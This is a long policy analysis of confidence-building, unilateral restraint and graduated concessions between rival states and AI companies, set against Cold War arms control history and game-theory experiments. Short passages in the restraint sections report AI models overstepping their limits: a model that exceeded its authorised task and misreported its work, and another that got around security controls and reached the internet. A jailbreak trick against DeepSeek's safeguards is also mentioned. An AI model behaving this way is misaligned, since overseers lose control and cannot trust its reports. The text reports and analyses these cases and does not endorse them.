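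Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Like the Helsinki rules, the Call leaves so much to each signatory that one can infer little about a signatory's intentions from its silence. Unlike the Helsinki rules, it does not include the two most important rivals, in this case the United States and China.

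A system card describes a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Shoker and colleagues favor system cards because they reveal what a model can do without revealing how to build it. But they see a serious weakness in that outsiders often can't check the results, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate a model's abilities.

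Voluntary publication was also too irregular for a missing report to be strong evidence of anything. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before its model card, and xAI released Grok 4 without a model card and published one later. Neither delay was a sign of hostile intent. California's requirement should make publication more regular, and a missing report would then be stronger evidence of a problem. Open-weight models are easier to check because outsiders can test them without the developer's cooperation, as an American government institute did with DeepSeek's models in 2025.

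Provenance tools record where a picture, recording or text came from, and watermarks hide a signal in the content. Shoker and colleagues cite a fake video from March 2022 in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Labels won't stop people who make such fakes, because these people can remove a watermark by paraphrasing a text or compressing an image, and can add a false one to genuine material. Marking genuine material would be more useful in a crisis. A state can start doing this alone by attaching a cryptographic signature to every official video, so that an unsigned video of its president would arouse suspicion.

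Joint exercises and shared tests depend more on the other side's willingness. In a table-top exercise, officials play through an imagined crisis and learn one another's procedures, but Shoker and colleagues admit that rivals with little trust find even this hard to organise. They also propose sharing datasets of requests that models should refuse, which would help small developers, who can't afford many outside experts. However, American export rules restrict some of the weapons information such a dataset would need, and many laboratories avoid testing for it.

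### Proposals for military AI

An outsider who sees a military drone stray across a border can't tell whether a commander ordered it or the software failed. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have therefore proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, mainly at sea and in the air. Shoker and colleagues illustrate the problem with the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. In their account, the ship's Aegis system first identified the plane as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew trusted the first reading. The Navy's investigators put more of the blame on the crew, finding that it had misread correct data. People still disagree about the roles of machine and crew even after an investigation, so a rival could hardly settle such a question during a crisis.

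The 1972 rules would only partly transfer to drones. A rule to stay away from ships launching aircraft can apply to a drone as easily as to a pilot. The yearly review worked by getting officers to change their orders, and a navy could similarly change a drone's software. But the navy might not be able to explain why the drone had misbehaved, or promise that the correction would hold in a new situation.

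Governments can also describe their procedures without revealing the systems themselves. Shoker and colleagues suggest publishing the minimum standards that a military AI system must meet, the capabilities that need special approval and the officials who give it. The Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons already does some of this. Neither the United States nor China has yet published a procedure for carrying out their November agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Exchanging the relevant approval rules would be a modest first step. It would not prove that either government follows them, though a later departure from a published rule would be noticeable.

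### The precedent of cyber measures

The 2023 workshop left out cyber risks because other forums already dealt with them. The most alarming AI incidents of 2026 were computer break-ins, so those forums now look like the closest precedent.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki process, adopted eleven voluntary cyber measures in December 2013 and five more in 2016. Its members, including Russia and the United States, agreed to name contact points, share their views of threats, explain their terminology and consult one another to avoid misunderstandings. Most have named contacts, and the OSCE has tested whether they answer. But in December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine, and in June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. Western governments attributed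 both attacks to Russian military intelligence. The OSCE measures, like the US–Russia cyber channel, were of little use against deliberate attacks.

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Two confidence-building measures accompanied this limit on conduct: a regular dialogue between ministers and a hotline for urgent complaints. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding, so the understanding may have reinforced it but can't have started it. The US indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014, Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and Washington's threat of sanctions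 in 2015 may also have contributed.

Ministers met three times before Obama left office. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a new one in 2017, which met once. In late 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said publicly that China had gone well outside the limits of the agreement, and American prosecutors charged two men with stealing trade secrets for Chinese intelligence. The agreement had never covered spying for national security, and a victim who finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell how the stolen files will be used.

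Advance notice of military exercises worked during the Cold War because satellites and spies could see the troops anyway. A neighbour could check the notice against what it saw, and could tell when troops gathered without one. Outsiders cannot watch a team prepare a cyberattack, so they cannot tell when a notice is missing. Most training of AI models is equally hidden. Confidence-building measures for AI should therefore work best when they cover events outsiders can observe, such as the release of a model, the construction of a large data centre or an incident with a victim.

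### Do such measures help a rival or replace real limits?

A developer that explains what its model can do may help others catch up. Shoker and colleagues reply that safety research and performance research are largely separate, so companies can share safety tests and keep their training methods secret. This is only partly right. Competitors who learn that a model can find long-hidden security flaws know that the goal is reachable, and they can use a good test of a dangerous skill to train a model in that skill. A full account of how someone got past a safeguard is close to a set of instructions for doing it again.

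The Stockholm rules handled a similar problem by limiting what visitors saw. Hosts had to give observers a map, daily briefings and a view of the main units, but could keep them out of restricted locations and defence sites. A government could likewise disclose when a developer tested a model, who approved its release and which kinds of danger the tests covered, while withholding the methods.

The side that is behind may fear disclosure because it would reveal the gap. When Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that each superpower let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, Moscow denounced the idea as espionage. The Soviet Union had far fewer bombers than many Americans believed, and photographs would have exposed this. A Chinese government that wanted to seem closer to the lead in AI than it was would have a similar motive for secrecy. Governments would probably agree more readily to exchange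 information about recent incidents than about capabilities, because it would reveal less about who is ahead.

Another worry is that leaders will sign harmless measures to avoid real limits. Rotfeld notes that in Europe, hopes for confidence-building rose when talks on reducing weapons were getting nowhere. But the troop talks were failing for other reasons, and nobody has shown that they would have succeeded without the Helsinki rules. Governments also found stricter confidence-building measures harder to accept than force cuts. Darilek records that in 1990 NATO and Warsaw Pact governments agreed to reduce their forces but dropped proposals for binding limits on exercises and on the removal of tanks from storage.

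The time these measures take is a more serious difficulty for AI. Europe needed eleven years to get from voluntary notices to compulsory inspections, and four more to reach a treaty on tanks and artillery. Estimates of the American lead in AI are in months. If the United States and China spend several years getting used to exchanging incident reports, the models in those reports will be long out of date by the time the two countries discuss limits. They could shorten the process by negotiating limits and confidence-building measures at the same time, as European governments did from 1989, when talks on troop cuts and confidence-building ran side by side in Vienna.

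## Unilateral restraint

Unilateral restraint means giving up or delaying something without a prior agreement that the rival will do the same. Unlike a confidence-building measure, it limits what the restrained side can do, and a leader can begin it without years of talks. AI companies have promised or practised it several times since 2018, usually while warning that none of them can sustain much of it alone.

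### Three forms

Restraint is unconditional if a side will hold back regardless of what its rival does. It is conditional in advance if the side promises to hold back once the rival does too. It is revocable if the side holds back now but will stop doing so if the rival doesn't match it.

The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma show why the form of restraint matters. A rival that faces unconditional restraint gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back, so it races. A rival that believes a conditional promise has to choose between 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. With revocable restraint, the result depends on how long the competition lasts and how soon the restrained side notices that its rival is racing. If it notices after one round and races from then on, the rival gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. That comes to 7 over three rounds, compared with 9 for matching the restraint.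 Over two rounds, both choices give 6. If noticing takes two rounds, matching is better only when the competition lasts more than four rounds.

In a stag hunt even unconditional restraint can work, because a rival that is sure of it has no wish to race.

Two governments can make conditional promises, each agreeing to stop if the other does, yet both carry on because neither goes first. A side that offers revocable restraint does go first, but its rival may exploit this for a time, and it has to watch the rival closely. Unconditional restraint requires no monitoring and suits weapons that a country would hardly miss.

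### Four Cold War cases

| Restraint | Form | What the first side gave up | What the rival did | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Conditional in advance | All nuclear tests | Stopped testing for almost three years | No limit survived, but a partial ban followed in 1963 |
| Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Unconditional | Its whole biological arsenal | Signed a ban, then secretly expanded its own programme | The American renunciation and the ban |
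| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–1987 | Revocable | Nuclear tests for 18 months | Went on testing | Cooperation in measuring explosions |
| Presidential nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Partly unconditional, partly revocable | Thousands of short-range nuclear weapons | Announced similar cuts eight days later | Most of the withdrawals |

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing began with a failed attempt. In March the Soviet Union, having just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing, but the United States was about to start its own series and went ahead. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too. The Soviets tested twice more in early November and then stopped. Eisenhower said that these tests had released him from his offer, but he kept to it.

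At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history, and it must have prepared many of them while still observing the moratorium. The United States answered with underground tests within weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a series in the atmosphere. Arms controllers use the term "breakout" for the danger that one side will leave or cheat on an agreement and get ahead before the others can respond.

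Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. His advisers doubted that the weapons had much military use, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. It also had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that poorer countries could build. The army had destroyed its stockpile by 1973. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

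Many Soviet officials had assumed that the American programme had continued in secret. Nixon's restraint was real, but they had no way to verify it, even under the treaty. It is harder to show that his restraint hurt the United States, since an American stockpile of anthrax would not have protected anyone in Sverdlovsk or Washington.

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He offered to continue the moratorium if the United States joined, and extended it repeatedly when the United States did not. The Reagan administration replied that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, and it carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The moratorium had some effect on American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for most tests, although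 it dropped the measure before the bill became law. That summer Soviet scientists let a private American group install seismometers near the main Soviet test site.

The 1991 initiatives followed a failed coup in Moscow, which had made both governments worry about who controlled Soviet warheads. On 27 September President Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its ships. He invited Moscow to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Some of the naval weapons went into storage, so he could have brought them back. Gorbachev responded on 5 October with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. A treaty would have taken far longer, since START I had taken nine years to negotiate. But neither side agreed to inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had never fully carried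 out its pledges. Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads, according to independent estimates.

The rival matched the restraint in 1958 and 1991 but not in 1969 or 1985, and the form of the restraint explains little of the difference. In 1958 both governments faced public anger about fallout, and in 1991 both wanted Soviet warheads back under firm control. In 1969 Soviet leaders wanted germ weapons and could hide them, and in 1985 the Reagan administration wanted to test nuclear weapons. Four famous cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that restraint works mainly by giving a rival a quick way to do what it already has some reason to do.

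### Promises and pauses by AI companies

In 2018 OpenAI was worried about a rush to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

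OpenAI promised in advance to stop competing with a rival that was close enough and careful enough, so that the leader would have time to be careful. The condition was unusual because it did not require the rival to hold back. The weak point was that OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival met the test, and a company can easily find fault with its competitors. OpenAI has never announced that a rival did. As Euronews (2026) reported, the company's new principles of April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, and *Our principles* states that OpenAI must be prepared to update its positions. The old promise was still on the company's website in June, so its status is unclear.

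Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 matched levels of capability in its own models with safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed itself to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy's wording, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was a little softer: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". The pause did not depend on what other companies did.

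In February 2026 Anthropic replaced an unconditional safety commitment with a conditional one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep to the industry-wide standard when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

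The company gave other reasons as well. Anthropic (2026) admits that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials ended. The policy might also have required some security measures that no company could achieve without help from the state. The trouble with thresholds is also a reason to doubt the new promise, because a developer that can't tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold will find it even harder to judge a competitor's.

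The old policy did push Anthropic to build filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. But by the company's own account, it gave up the promise before the situation it feared, pausing alone while others raced, had arisen. Anthropic's published version history lists three further revisions by the end of May 2026. Nixon could also have changed his mind, but reversing his decision would have been harder than editing a company document because he would have had to rebuild a stockpile.

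OpenAI went beyond promising restraint in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it truthfully reported what it had done. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide.

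OpenAI shelved the model unconditionally, without asking anyone else to hold one back. It probably gave up less than the headlines implied, because customers have little use for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, just as Nixon's generals had little use for anthrax. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's training delay gave up something the company clearly wanted. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced several voluntary steps towards the laws he was proposing. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model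 pretraining to January* (2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing capabilities to safety work. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on stronger ones.

The delay was unconditional, because Anthropic had already begun it and did not require any rival to follow. The 14-day wait is closer to revocable restraint. Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it at any time, though it has not said it will do so if competitors don't copy it. The company held back nine months after giving up its promise to pause, but a promise would have given competitors some idea of what it will do next time.

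### What six weeks amounts to

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model simulates AI research as a loop in which better AI models speed up the research that leads to the next ones. The estimate assumes that pretraining is delayed by six weeks while all other research and development continues. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect.

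Getting the new model six weeks late can set Anthropic's research back by only a few days, because researchers keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the January run can use whatever they learn. If the new model would have made research 6 percent faster, a 42-day delay would lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of research. If it would have made research 20 percent faster, the loss would be about eight days.

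Forecasters have used the same group's work to estimate the effect of stronger measures.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model may assist AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
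| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Cap of 15 percent on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the figure for superintelligence and explains that a wait does so little because developers carry on with their best existing model, which is only slightly weaker than the one they are holding back. The estimate for the cap, which would start in January 2027, is from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The cap has the largest effect because it slows the research itself. All these numbers are rough, and those for the waits assume that developers observe the waits throughout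 the period in which AI takes over AI research. A delay by one company would also matter less if a competitor was going to reach the dangerous capability first.

Anthropic wanted to shift work toward safety as well as buy calendar time. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety instead of capabilities, that is more than 11 years of one person's work. Outsiders can't yet judge what the effort achieved, because the model doesn't exist.

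### Does restraint hand over the lead?

The usual objection to unilateral restraint is that a careful developer who slows down only lets a careless one take the lead. Anthropic relied on this argument in February, and Amodei still uses a version of it against a complete pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The argument has four premises: the rival is close, it is less careful, it would not slow down too, and it gains what the restrained side loses.

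There is good evidence that rivals are close. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore calls six weeks "very substantial", and it is about a quarter of a six-month lead. But if Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic loses only days of technical progress. That would be too little to slow AI down much or to give rivals a technical lead, though Anthropic may lose some customers while its next model is late. The closeness of rivals matters far more for a long pause. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably requires an international agreement.

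It is harder to establish whether the rival is less careful. In September 2025 an American government institute found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This supports the view that Chinese companies are less careful, but those models are now old, and the test measured resistance to misuse, not the risk that developers lose control. The record among American companies is mixed. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) notes that OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. OpenAI has also halted training and shelved a finished model. Companies are hard to compare because one that reports its accidents looks worse than one that hides them. Every developer can therefore believe that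 it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will slow down.

The history of safety policies is mildly encouraging about whether a rival would slow down too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's in 2023. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take an interest in it. However, his account supports his own strategy, and writing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also sets the opposite example, because its own race towards superintelligence makes others race too.

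OpenAI has also slowed down, but not in response to Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's two top executives proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. These would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that such a limit would help but that developers could game it. OpenAI's actions and proposals suggest that it would accept mutual restraint,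 as one would hope in a stag hunt, but a company can propose future limits without giving anything up.

American restraint might slow Chinese companies even if they did not choose to slow down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies paced themselves, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on copying, and it would end once a Chinese company caught up. To persuade Beijing to choose restraint, Lifland favours something close to the revocable form, in which the United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Gorbachev's 18-month moratorium on nuclear testing is a warning that this may not work, because the US government wanted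 to keep testing and did so.

The last premise is that one side's loss is the other's gain. The Soviet germ programme is a counterexample, since the Soviet Union gained a huge arsenal without taking much of value from the United States. Parrack doubts the premise for AI as well. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might be no slower overall. Parrack also thinks the most important American advantage is a lead over China of about nine to one in computing power, rather than a lead of a few months in research.

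By Parrack's estimate, a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. It could therefore keep up with the Chinese company while using less than a third of its computing power for research, leaving the rest for customers and safety work. The advantage would shrink if Beijing pooled its companies' chips or if American export controls failed. It also doesn't protect an American company that slows down from American rivals that don't. A single company therefore has more reason to fear losing its lead than the United States as a whole does. If the government required all American companies to slow down together, it would remove much of the risk that each faces in slowing down alone.

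## Graduated reciprocal tension reduction

When a government makes a single act of restraint, its rival has to guess what the act means and whether another will follow. Charles Osgood thought a government could remove much of this doubt by making a series of small concessions according to published rules. He called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT) and set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

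In October 1961, Osgood told a meeting at Harvard that every hostile move in the arms race brought a hostile answer and made each side look more like a bogeyman to the other, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He hoped that governments so quick to copy each other's threats might also copy each other's concessions. Early that year, Moscow had freed the surviving crew of an American spy plane, Kennedy had repeated that U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had ended, and newspapers in both countries had changed their tone. Osgood suggested that Washington might next give up some foreign bases, or change its early-warning system so that it would also warn Moscow of an American attack.

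### Osgood's rules

| Rule | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Announce the series in advance and say that it is meant to reduce tension | The rival takes a lone concession for an accident or a trick |
| Keep each step small | One betrayal does serious harm |
| Carry out each step as announced | The rival stops believing the announcements |
| Invite an answer, but don't demand one | Each side waits for the other to go first |
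| Continue for a time without an answer | A slow or divided government never gets round to answering |
| Keep the power to retaliate, and use it in proportion | Exploiting the concessions costs the rival nothing |
| Enlarge the steps when the rival answers | The exchange never gets beyond gestures |

Osgood wanted the United States to keep its nuclear deterrent throughout. He also wanted steps the rival could check for itself, because he expected people to misunderstand words until actions made them clear. In 1980 he expanded his list to ten criteria, which, according to Sarah Bidgood, put much more weight on protecting the side that goes first.

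GRIT differs from tit for tat, the rule that won Robert Axelrod's tournament of computer programs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. As Econlib's *Tit for Tat in Politics* explains, tit for tat begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. This works well from a fresh start, but if two rivals are already racing and both follow the rule, they will race forever. Under GRIT, one of them makes a concession anyway and then makes another. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (1 each if both race, 3 each if both hold back, 0 for holding back alone), the initiator loses 1 in each unanswered round of full restraint. Three such rounds lose 3, and two rounds of mutual restraint then bring in 4 more than racing would have. Smaller concessions reduce both the loss and the gain.

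GRIT differs from appeasement, which means giving a rival what it demands in the hope that it will stop demanding. Under GRIT, the initiator chooses the concessions, remains able to punish the rival, and stops after a time if the rival only takes advantage. But the first two or three steps may look the same under either policy, especially to the initiator's opponents at home.

### How much a concession proves

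Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is trustworthy at 0.3. A trustworthy rival prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead alone, as in the stag hunt, while an exploiter has the opposite preference, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The rival then makes a concession that a trustworthy government would make with probability 0.9 and an exploiter with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, trust rises to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.56. Restraint became the better choice in the stag hunt at one half, so the government now has reason to reciprocate.

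If exploiters make the same concession with probability 0.8, trust rises only to about 0.33, which is too low to change anything. The concession has to be a costly signal, one that an exploiter would much rather not send. A second concession of that kind would raise trust to 0.79, enough even where being exploited is a disaster and the threshold is three quarters. If exploiters make each concession with probability 0.8, it takes eight to raise trust above one half, and only if each is fresh evidence. That is doubtful, because an exploiter who has decided to fake the first will probably fake them all.

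The same arithmetic explains why Osgood insisted on carrying out each step. If the rival lets the date pass without making the first kind of concession, trust falls from 0.3 to about 0.06.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) explains where such differences in behaviour come from. Its central result is that two trustworthy players can reassure each other if trustworthy players will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Both types lose equally when exploited, but an untrustworthy player who cooperates also gives up what it could have gained by exploiting the other.

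*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tests a version of the model in the laboratory. Two players meet twice. Each is either trustworthy or an exploiter, and knows its own type but not the other's. In the second meeting, a trustworthy player earns $1 for mutual cooperation and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperator, while an exploiter earns 67 cents for mutual cooperation and $1 for exploiting a cooperator. Both types earn 33 cents if both players defect and nothing if the other player exploits them. The first meeting has the same payoffs multiplied by a number *a*, which sets how much is at stake in the first concession.

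An exploiter will cooperate at first if this lets it cheat a trusting partner later. With these payoffs, faking cooperation stops being worthwhile when *a* is at least 2*t*, where *t* is the initial level of trust. If *t* is below one half, a trustworthy player will risk the first step as long as *a* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Between these two limits, only trustworthy players cooperate, so the signal is fully credible.

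| Initial trust | Smallest first stake that exploiters won't fake | Largest first stake that trustworthy players will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

(The stakes are multiples of those in the second meeting.) Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can always find a suitable signal, however little they trust each other to begin with. The table is consistent with this, since the range never closes, but it becomes very narrow. A government that trusts its rival at 5 percent would have to size its first concession more precisely than anyone can in foreign policy. Kydd's model also corrects Osgood's second rule, because a step can be too small as well as too large.

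### Experiments

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested Osgood's idea in 1968 with a prisoner's dilemma presented as disarmament, in which players could convert missiles into factories. Some students played each other, while others faced a scripted opponent that either matched their moves or was slightly more conciliatory. Students cooperated more with both kinds of scripted opponent than with each other, which supports restraint in general but doesn't show that GRIT works better than matching. In more complicated versions of the game, players could ask to inspect the other side's weapons or launch a surprise attack. Some tried to deceive the inspectors, and some attacked out of fear even when the attack had almost no chance of success.

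*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) compared GRIT with other strategies more directly. Thirty-two groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against one of four scripts. The GRIT script opened with a general statement of intent, announced its choices, and retaliated to some extent when players exploited it. Another script made deceptive announcements, and a third played tit for tat without announcing anything. GRIT drew the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. However, GRIT differed from tit for tat in both its announcements and its generosity, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The samples were also small, with about eight groups for each script.

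Another experiment supports the rule about retaliation. A scripted opponent punished subjects who had penalised it, then began sending honest promises to cooperate. Subjects who had met equal retaliation were more cooperative at first, but the effect wore off. The experimenters thought this was probably because the opponent never retaliated when subjects exploited its promises.

In all these games the conciliatory opponent was a script, so no participant had to risk making the first concession. Yoder and Haynes instead had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play both sides of Kydd's game for money, in sessions of 24 to 43 games. Players saw on the computer their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

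The results went in the direction Kydd's mechanism predicts. When the first stake was a fifth of the second, fewer than 60 percent of cooperative signals came from trustworthy players, so a signal revealed little about its sender. When the first stake was twice the second, nearly 85 percent did, but many trustworthy players no longer dared to cooperate. Two trustworthy partners were most likely to end up cooperating when the first stake was between these sizes.

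The effect was disappointingly small. According to the model, two trustworthy players should always have cooperated in the second meeting under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. At the lowest level of trust, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even with middling stakes. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions to favour cooperation, and their players could see each other's moves perfectly. Governments have more time to think and more ways to talk, but they must interpret moves they can only partly see.

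### Kennedy in 1963

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni made the best-known historical case for GRIT in a 1967 study of what he called the Kennedy experiment. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming the Voice of America. Within a week Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would stop building strategic bombers. The test ban treaty followed in August, and in October Kennedy approved a large wheat sale to the Soviet Union. Etzioni put these moves in chronological order and found that Moscow responded in proportion, at least in the short run.

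The order of events fits GRIT, but both sides were already moving toward agreement. Kennedy announced in the same speech that test ban talks would take place in Moscow, and the Soviet Union had accepted the idea of a hotline in April. The missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn, so each might have made its concessions without the other's. Some of these concessions also required little sacrifice, because the United States had recently completed a long series of tests and the Soviet Union was turning from bombers to missiles.

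There is no firm evidence that Kennedy was following Osgood, though Bidgood found that Osgood's book reached the White House. Kennedy's White House files list it, including a copy sent by a man in Ann Arbor. She counts Kennedy and the elder President Bush as examples of the approach, but in 1991 Bush and Gorbachev exchanged a few large packages of cuts rather than a long series of small steps.

### The statistics and the argument over Gorbachev

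*Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) covers the whole Cold War. It uses data sets in which researchers had scored reported events between the United States, the Soviet Union and China as friendly or hostile, and estimates how each country's behaviour responded to the others'. It finds that all three practised reciprocity, and that relations improved in a pattern of two steps forward and one step back. *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1991) describes the three countries' behaviour as a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. Routine is a reason to continue conciliatory steps even when the other side has not responded, since a government that mostly repeats its past behaviour will be slow to respond to anything.

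They also simulated different strategies, and the most effective was a progressive form of GRIT, in which cooperation rises steadily. But such a simulation assumes that a country would respond to an unusual policy as it had responded to ordinary ones, and an adversary that recognises a long series of concessions might wait for the next.

Gorbachev's test moratorium and troop cut were close to a real trial of the strategy. In *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff looked for an effect of such steps in monthly data from 1948 to 1989. Soviet behaviour towards the United States became more cooperative when Gorbachev took office, and stayed that way. His unilateral initiatives had no statistically detectable additional effect.

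This is weaker evidence against GRIT than it seems. The study measured how cooperatively Moscow behaved towards Washington, whereas GRIT is supposed to change the behaviour of the side that receives the concessions. It also looked for a jump in cooperation in the months when Moscow made an announcement, but trust might build slowly. Schneider and colleagues point out that their data barely register tacit bargaining. The study does cast doubt on a grand plan. It also cites the political scientist Alexander George's objection that the test moratorium had too many conditions to count as GRIT.

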